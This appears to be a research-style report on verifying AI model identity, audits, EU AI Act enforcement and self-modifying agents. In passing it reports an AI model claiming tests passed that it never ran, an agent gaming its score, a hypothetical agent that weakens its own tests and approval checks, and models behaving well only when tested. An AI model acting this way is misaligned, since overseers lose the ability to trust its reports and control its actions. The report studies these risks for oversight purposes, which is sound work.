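In October 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on the protections in Intel and AMD processors. They attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and in some cases recovered the secret keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could produce a valid-looking attestation for a machine running software other than what the attestation describes. Intel and AMD say their protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

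A dishonest host has physical access to the server, unlike an ordinary hacker, and the host is often the company the customer wants to check. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when a separate company controls the machines, or when independent inspectors can check the data centre. Even without these safeguards, attestation prevents a host from changing the software remotely without detection, if the protections work, and it makes accidental changes easy to see.

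### Mathematical proofs of an answer

A provider can avoid relying on a chipmaker by supplying a mathematical proof that an answer came from particular weights. This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, after the provider has committed to C, and check whether

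A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes only about 50 million multiplications. If C contains an error, a random list of zeros and ones will reveal it at least half the time. With 20 separate lists, the chance of missing it is below one in a million.

In this simple version, the verifier needs the weights. Proof systems for language models remove that requirement. The provider commits to the weights once, expresses the whole calculation as equations, and answers random questions that each combine many equations. The verifier checks these answers against the commitment. A provider that used other weights would have almost no chance of answering correctly. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A closed developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced a response while keeping the weights secret.

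Producing the proof takes much more work than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

Some published estimates greatly overstate how long zkLLM takes. Ong and colleagues calculated that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. They assumed that each token needs its own proof and that each proof takes 803 seconds to check. Karvonen and colleagues identify the 803 seconds as proving time, which fits the short checking time for the 7-billion-weight model.

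*Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time on the larger model at 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, or about 0.4 seconds a token. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token text in one go would take about 13 minutes, plus a one-off calculation to commit to the weights.

Newer systems are faster still. *Sable* introduces one that takes about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token. Part of the improvement comes from a more powerful graphics chip, and the system is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs could reveal information about the weights. The paper also cites FlashProve, which does hide the weights and has reached a similar speed on a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

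Timings from different papers are hard to compare. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 took 104 seconds with 32 processor threads. Another system, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, but its developers didn't state the number of tokens. Some results also include estimates. *NanoZK* (2026) timed proofs for complete model blocks only at small sizes, then extrapolated to a block the size of GPT-2's.

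Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of each calculation. Their software divides the model into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. It always proves the first and last parts, which connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer, and a random selection of the others.

| System and model | What it proved | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
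| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | The whole calculation | 388 s | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | All 47 parts | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | No |
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama | 7 of 47 parts | 277 s | 1.7 s | No |
| Lim and Yong, Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | No |

The 70-billion-weight result is impressive for its size but provides weak evidence about any one answer. If one of the 161 parts subject to random checking were false, the proof would have only a 1.9% chance of including it. A verifier would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it. The proving time also excludes computing the answer, which took about half a day in the number format the proof required.

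Language models normally use numbers with fractional parts, but Lim and Yong's software converts these numbers to whole numbers. On TinyLlama, the converted model agreed with the original on the most likely token about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore shows that the converted model produced the answer, but it doesn't show that this model behaves like the one the customer knows.

Proofs can be much faster if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also introduces a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the ones along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it included some of the weights, which a developer that keeps its weights private may not want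 to reveal.

### Proofs of training

A proof of inference starts from finished weights. A developer that also wants to show how it made those weights has to keep records during training. In proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer records the starting weights, the batches of data in the order it used them, the training settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

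The verifier loads one of the checkpoints, repeats the recorded training steps up to the next one, and compares the results. Rounding makes small differences unavoidable, so the verifier accepts the segment if

distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) ≤ tolerance

The verifier can save work by checking only some segments. Jia and colleagues suggested checking those where the weights changed most, since an invented training history may need an unusually large jump to reach the final model.

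These records take up a lot of space. For a model with 70 billion weights, 1,000 checkpoints at 16-bit precision would take 140 terabytes, not including the other values needed to resume training. The verifier also needs access to the training data, which developers are often unwilling to share. A developer that didn't keep the records can't recreate them without repeating the training.

Later researchers found ways to fake such a record with less computation than training takes. A forger can start with someone else's finished model and invent a series of checkpoints leading up to it, keeping each step small enough to pass. Other work showed that different batches of data can produce almost the same change in the weights. A record that passes may therefore describe a possible history of the model instead of the real one.

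In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger check. The developer gives the verifier a full record of the training, including the data and the code. The verifier reruns some segments and also tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on. If the developer invented the data for a segment, this effect should be missing. Kuditipudi and colleagues later used the same effect to trace copied models.

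The method caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But it can miss a small amount of undisclosed data, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that could be enough to create a backdoor. The verifier also needs evidence that the starting weights were truly random, to guard against the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues described.

A zero-knowledge proof of training could let a developer prove how it trained a model while keeping the data and weights secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Proving a challenge of 512 tokens took between 16 and 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. These times are encouraging for a single challenge, but developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

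### What these proofs leave open

Even if a provider could prove that a certain file produced an answer, the file could still contain a backdoor, give dangerous advice or perform worse than an older model. Trusted hardware can run a harmful model just as it can run a safe one. A customer would have evidence of safety only if someone had tested that same file, and the evidence would be no better than the tests.

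The name attached to the file could also be wrong. Lim and Yong note that a commitment fixes particular weights, not a marketing name. A company that registers the models it runs could register a cheap one under a famous name and then prove, correctly, that it was using the registered weights. Someone independent has to confirm which model the weights belong to.

Verifying a file also doesn't confirm what its developer says about how it was made. A developer might claim in a signed component list that it licensed all its training data, but the signature wouldn't prove it. Even a sound proof of training would show only which text the developer used, not whether it had permission. Each of these proofs describes a system at a particular moment, so a system that later changes its own instructions or weights would need a new one.

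| Method | What it proves | Whom it relies on | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is unchanged since the holder of a key signed it | The signer | Very low | In use |
| Component list | What the supplier says the product contains | The supplier | Mostly staff time | Standard formats available |
| Version named by its hash | Which version the host says it is running | The host | Low | In use at Replicate |
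| Rerunning a sample | The checked answers fit the stated model | A verifier with the weights, and a fair random choice | One extra run per checked answer | In use for some open models |
| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded particular software and weights | The chipmaker, and whoever has physical access | Under 3% to about 20% of speed | In use, but rare for language models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | An answer follows from committed weights | The cryptography and, in some systems, whoever set it up | From seconds to many minutes per answer | Research prototypes |
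| Proof of training | The recorded training could have produced the weights | A verifier with the data, unless the proof is zero-knowledge | Many stored checkpoints and some repeated training | Research |

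## What can regulators, auditors and deployers find out?

Few providers attest to what their servers are running, and proofs of inference are still mostly research prototypes. Anyone who wants to check a provider's claims therefore needs access to the system or to the provider's records. Regulators can demand access by law, auditors usually have to negotiate for it, and deployers get what their contracts allow.

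### What each level of access can settle

An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures. Queries also test the whole system at once, so an auditor who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

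| Access | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the product give a harmful answer to this prompt? | Would the model answer if a filter did not step in? |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Does the model answer when no filter blocks it? | Does it have abilities that it has learned not to show? |
| Weights and activations | Does a little further training bring out such an ability? | Are the company's servers running these weights? |
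| Internal records | Which changes did the company log between testing and release? | Did anyone make a change without logging it? |

Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, so comparing the two shows roughly how much difference those safeguards make. But a model can also learn to refuse during training, and switching off the classifiers doesn't undo that.

An auditor with the weights can train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. If an ability comes back that easily, anyone who stole the weights could restore it too.

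Access to the weights can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor who can only query a model has to look for a pattern in its answers to tell whether it panders to users based on their politics. With the weights, she can also try to train a simple classifier on the model's activations to detect whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information to adjust its answers. However, Sheshadri and colleagues' results showed that activations are not always the best place to look.

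Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to a company's internal records, such as training data, code and the results of its own tests. These records can help auditors explain a failure as well as find it. For example, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training will know which biases to look for.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves. But that evidence covers only the version the auditor queries, and the API can behave differently from the product, as it did during the Claude Code faults. A good audit would therefore test the live product as well as the weights and records. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditors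 had, so that readers can judge how much a clean result means.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers worry that an auditor could leak their weights or trade secrets. A leak could also endanger the public if it let criminals run a powerful model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections.

A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses there through a special API. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The developer still has to limit which numbers come back. Part of a model's calculation has the form

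y = W × x

where x is a list of activations, W is a table of weights and y is the result. An auditor who sees enough pairs of x and y can solve for W. If x contains 4,096 numbers, 4,096 suitably different pairs are enough in principle. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer thinks that a request would reveal too much.

Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts and laws that punish leaks and restrict conflicts of interest.

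These precedents address much of the objection. Developers already trust their own employees with the same secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire those employees. But an API that is both flexible and secure is hard to design, and on-site audits are expensive.

### What the European Commission can demand

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of that May, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but could not say whether it would get access.

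On August 2, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can now go through these steps:

1. It discusses compliance with the provider. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice".
2. It formally requests documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act.
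3. It evaluates the model under Article 92, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
4. It requires the provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

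The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer, obstructs an evaluation or breaks the underlying rules.

Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights, internal access and the infrastructure hosting the model. Together with document requests, these would give the Commission every kind of access in the table above. The Commission could still miss a change that nobody recorded, although employees can now report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool.

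The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in the informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the replies concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

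In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also notes that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. It may have had good reasons, but the public can't tell whether it knows. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers say, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

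The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Which regulator is responsible also depends on who built the product. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. A bank's assistant built on Claude would normally fall to a national authority. The AI Office's procedures for cases about systems rather than models were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on them.

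### When a changed model counts as new

The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to another company's high-risk system, such as software that decides who gets a loan, takes on the provider's legal duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

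For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold based on computing power. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If the original developer used 2 trillion tokens, a company that keeps the same number of weights would cross the threshold after training on about 670 billion more.

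When a developer updates its own model, however, the guidelines treat the later training as part of the same model's life cycle. Under that approach, OpenAI's five updates to GPT-4o would not have created a new model. Developers still have to keep their technical documentation up to date.

The threshold misses many changes that users would notice. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, it is mainly about fine-tuning, while a company can change a system's prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing or tools without any training. It also misses some dangerous changes to the weights. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each would take only 50,000 tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the 670 billion in the example above. Yet the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite suggest that so little training could remove most of a model's safeguards.

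The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly fills this gap for the most advanced models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their safety reports when new tools, further training or more computation per answer materially change what a model can do. But "materially" is open to interpretation, and Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

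### Which changes should trigger disclosure?

Regulators can't examine every update in the same depth. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes a study by the Future Society, a policy organisation, of 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. They defined risk broadly, so the larger figure includes updates that made a model available on a new platform. They recommend full risk assessments for updates that add abilities, features or platforms, and simpler checks or exemptions for minor improvements.

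Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own obligation:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a prompt, classifier, router, tool or similar part | Log and disclose it within a fixed period |

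Under a component trigger, Anthropic would have had to disclose the word limits it added to Claude Code, even though its tests had shown no harm. A drift trigger might have caught OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users, if some of the prompts tested for flattery. None of the triggers would necessarily have caught Anthropic's misrouting bug, which affected very few requests at first.

A provider that knows which prompts a regulator uses could pass the tests by keeping its system's answers to those prompts steady while other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Component triggers don't depend on test scores, but outsiders would still have to trust the provider to report the change.

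The numerical thresholds are also unsettled. Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations, and they expect providers to resist the cost and loss of flexibility.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve some changes to AI medical devices before manufacturers make them. A predetermined change control plan works as follows:

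1. When the manufacturer applies to sell a device, it lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
2. For each change, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, and what score the new version must reach. It also explains how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.
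4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the plan sets the limits for later updates.
5. The manufacturer can then release a listed change without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, AI software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan. The FDA's rules for this type of device require the manufacturer to state how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must also specify the measures, methods and pass marks for testing changes within the plan.

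This suits a product with one main job. Ultrasound specialists can judge whether an image is good enough for a diagnosis, but no single score can show that an update to ChatGPT is acceptable for tenants, programmers and novelists. Such plans would be more practical for individual parts of a general-purpose system. For example, a provider could commit in advance to release a new biology classifier only if it blocked at least a set share of dangerous requests and wrongly blocked no more than a set share of harmless ones.

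Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it in the original assessment.

### Documenting a system that you cannot inspect

Suppose a bank builds a loan-assessment tool on Claude, accessed through Amazon. The AI Act would generally treat the bank as the provider of a high-risk system because it built the tool. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system in its work, so the bank could be both. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to document how the tool works, how accurate it is and how people oversee it. But it can't inspect the model's weights or training data, and may not know about every filter between its software and the model.

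Anthropic must tell companies that build on its models what those models can and cannot do, so much of the bank's documentation will repeat Anthropic's claims. The bank can describe its own prompts and tools and report its own test results. It should make clear which statements it has checked and which it has taken from Anthropic. If the bank believes a model provider has broken the rules, it can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

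A contract can secure some of what the law doesn't guarantee. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for:

- a fixed snapshot, with a minimum period before the provider retires it;
- advance notice of changes to classifiers, routing or numerical precision, and prompt notice of urgent ones;
- the identifier of the model that produced each answer, in a log the deployer can keep;
- permission to test the service and share the results with regulators;
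- a right to leave without penalty if the service no longer passes agreed tests.

The contract also has to be with the company that provides the deployer's access to the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon kept it listed until September 10, 143 days later. A deployer that read only Anthropic's retirement notice would have had the wrong date for Amazon's service.

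Small customers usually have to accept standard terms. Even a strong contract mainly gives the deployer a remedy after something goes wrong. The deployer still needs saved answers and regular tests to find out whether the provider has broken a promise.

### Permission to test

Some providers' terms could discourage those tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses that might cover it. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the development of competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that this could plausibly extend to benchmarking. These restrictions do not necessarily forbid ordinary safety research.

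Hosts can impose restrictions too. Even Together AI, which is unusually open about numerical precision, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms.

In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products, and news reports named benchmarking as one of the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a researcher who depends on the API for other work may not want to risk losing access.

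Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider within a set period. The condition on commercial motives could exclude the bank in the example above, and perhaps auditing firms, although both have good reasons to test. If testers had to notify the provider before an audit, the provider could treat the auditor's requests differently. Notifying the provider after the test but before publication would avoid this and still leave time for it to point out errors.

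### Evaluators inside the company

Some laws require audits for particular uses of AI. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions. The EU expects providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to involve external evaluators, and the AI Office is working out how to score those evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

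In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These promises are voluntary, and their value will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish.

According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, embedded evaluators have employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could learn about changes as engineers make them, including changes to models that the provider uses only internally. An auditor who visits once, or tests only the public API, would miss many of these changes.

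Working closely with a company's staff for months could also make evaluators less independent. The AI Office has called a workshop for January 2027 to discuss safeguards such as rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods. It is also asking how long a provider may delay a report's publication, and whether the report should state what the provider has removed and if the removals affect the conclusions.

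## What happens when a system changes its own code or weights?

Some AI systems can modify themselves by changing their own memory, instructions, code or weights in ways that affect their later behaviour. Outside evaluators who work inside a company can ask its engineers what they changed and why, but when a system has changed itself, there may be no engineer who knows. These changes range from easy to nearly impossible to read afterwards.

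### What a system can rewrite

The simplest case is stored memory. Claude Code keeps notes from one session to the next in files such as MEMORY.md. If it notes that a customer's tests must run in a certain order, it will work differently next time, even though its code and weights haven't changed.

An agent may also rewrite its instructions or its skills (saved procedures for particular kinds of task). Hyperagents, a 2026 research system, has a task agent and a meta agent that rewrites the task agent's instructions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make these changes.

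Other systems rewrite their harness code, such as the tools they use to search and edit files. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, Live-SWE-agent does this while working on a programming problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine does it between rounds of testing. A few research systems change their own weights. One of them, SEAL, writes its own training examples, and a fixed program then trains it on them.

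| What the system rewrites | Example | Research or product | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Claude Code's notes between sessions | Product | Text files, and session logs that partly show how they changed |
| Instructions and skills | Hyperagents (2026) | Research | The edited instructions, as text |
| Harness code | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Research | Every working version, with its edits and test scores |
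| Weights | SEAL (2025) | Research | The training text, the settings and the new weights, if the operator saves them |

Products tend to keep weaker records than the research systems. Gertler and colleagues found that Claude Code does not automatically save its full configuration at the start and end of a session, or keep a dedicated log of configuration changes. An investigator could reconstruct some of the history from session logs and differences between files.

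### Who approves the change

An AI system that writes code is not necessarily modifying itself in this sense. Roesner and Kohno (2026) point out in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude Code wrote much of the code for its own later versions, but people reviewed it. Gertler and colleagues describe an OpenAI team that built a product with about a million lines of code, none written by hand. A company can release such code the way it releases any other software, with a version number and someone who can block the release.

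A system that installs its own changes has no such step, so the new version starts running as soon as it passes whatever automatic checks the designers set up. In many products, the user can let an agent make some kinds of change freely and require approval for others.

Approving changes one at a time may not be enough. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. A reviewer might see a reason for each step, but together the steps leave the agent with more power and weaker checks on its work.

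### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that repeatedly rewrites a programming agent's harness. It started with one simple agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stayed the same throughout. Each round went as follows:

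1. **Test.** The agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system saves its score and logs.
2. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the logs and proposes one improvement to the agent.
3. **Edit.** The agent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Retest.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
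5. **Archive.** The system keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. It then chooses an agent from the archive for the next round, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best agents could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting all of it. They also made several attempts at a problem and used another model to pick the best one.

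Keeping weaker agents helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. The system reached just 23.0% when it kept only the latest working version. It reached 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits, which prevented gains in programming ability from improving later edits.

Some of the measured gain probably comes from choosing the highest of many scores. Suppose 20 equally good agents each have a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The best of them would typically score about 52% by luck alone. The final agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both.

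Tests on unfamiliar tasks suggest that much of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the changes to the harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But with the same model, the changes made to the agent developed on Polyglot raised its score on that benchmark by only about one percentage point, from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the second result hardly supports that claim.

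The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for keeping and choosing agents, which its designers fixed, and it does not retrain its language model. The designers ran it in an isolated environment and did not deploy any of the agents it produced.

### Proof and test scores

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. It contains a program that searches for mathematical proofs about the machine's own code. The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that

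expected utility with the change > expected utility without it

where utility is a number that measures how well the machine achieves its goal. Such a machine would never accept a change because of a lucky test score. The proof would still depend on the goal and on the assumptions about the world that the designers had written down. If they had left security out of the goal, the machine could prove that removing a security check was beneficial.

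Zhang and colleagues argue that for most changes to an AI system, it is impossible in practice to prove that the change will help, unless the designers make restrictive assumptions. For example, a new search tool might help one language model and confuse another, and no known theory predicts which. Their system therefore accepts test results as evidence.

Tests are practical but can reward the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from making up results for tools they had never run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this in very long conversations, and in one case it reported that a set of tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Self-modification produced real improvements, but one agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem.

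### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Given a passage of text, the model writes a list of facts that follow from it. The system then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

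The model also learns to write more useful lists. It writes several for the same passage, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each. The copies take the same quiz, and the system trains the model to write more lists like the one that produced the best score. After two rounds of this practice, Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
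|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list, before practice | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by the larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after practice | 47.0% |

In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and how to train on them. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% with practice. This is weak evidence of general ability, because Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles and selected ones that the model could solve with the right training.

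SEAL has limited control over its own training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that it chooses only the training data and certain settings, while a fixed procedure updates the weights. SEAL also relies on people to supply the questions used to check whether an update helped. Testing a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a model each time.

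When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An operator who saved every list would know exactly what the model had been trained on but could not tell from the lists what it had forgotten.

### When an evaluation goes out of date

Today's large commercial models don't learn from users while answering them. Developers train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, then repeat the process for the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on the weights staying frozen. If a model kept learning after release, a government institute could test one set of weights and the public would soon be using another.

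The essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant called CodeBot that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who object when it refuses a request have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. CodeBot could learn that giving in usually satisfies users, and slowly become willing to help people it should refuse. This could happen without anyone attacking it or deciding to weaken it. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but engineers had trained a distinct version that they could withdraw.

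Harmful behaviour could be harder to fix when it is in a model's weights than when it comes from stored memory. If an assistant gives dangerous advice because of a saved document, the operator can delete the document. Harmful habits in the weights have no separate file to delete, and the model's safety training is in those same weights. Frequent testing would help, but if the model also learned from the tests, it might learn to behave well only when it recognised one.

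CodeBot is hypothetical, and the essay acknowledges that leading models don't yet learn this way on a large scale. SEAL's forgetting supports one step of the argument by showing that updates can damage earlier learning. Zweiger and colleagues did not test whether updates would also erode safety training, but the fine-tuning experiments that Casper and colleagues cite make this plausible.

A developer could avoid much of the problem by letting a private copy learn and releasing it only after testing. Customers would wait longer for improvements, but each evaluation would again apply to a fixed model.

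Self-modifying harnesses can also outrun an evaluation, even when the weights never change. Suppose an agent can switch 20 features on or off independently. The number of possible configurations is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

An agent that can turn 20 of its own features on or off has about a million possible configurations. At one minute each, testing them all would take about two years. Testing each feature separately would take 20 minutes but would miss dangerous combinations, such as internet access and a tool that is harmless without it. The agent will use only a small fraction of these configurations, so it is more practical to record the ones it uses and to test risky combinations before allowing them.

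The speed of change causes a different problem. If an agent changes every five hours, the number of versions in a two-week evaluation is

14 × 24 / 5 ≈ 67

Evaluators who spread 1,000 questions evenly over the two weeks would ask each version only about 15. The final score would be an average over 67 versions and might not describe any of them well. This rate of change is realistic for a research system, since the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about the same time. Evaluators could freeze a copy and test that, but by the time they finished, the agent in use would be dozens of versions ahead.

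### Thompson's compiler

Knowing a system's current code may not be enough if an earlier version helped produce it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was the compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

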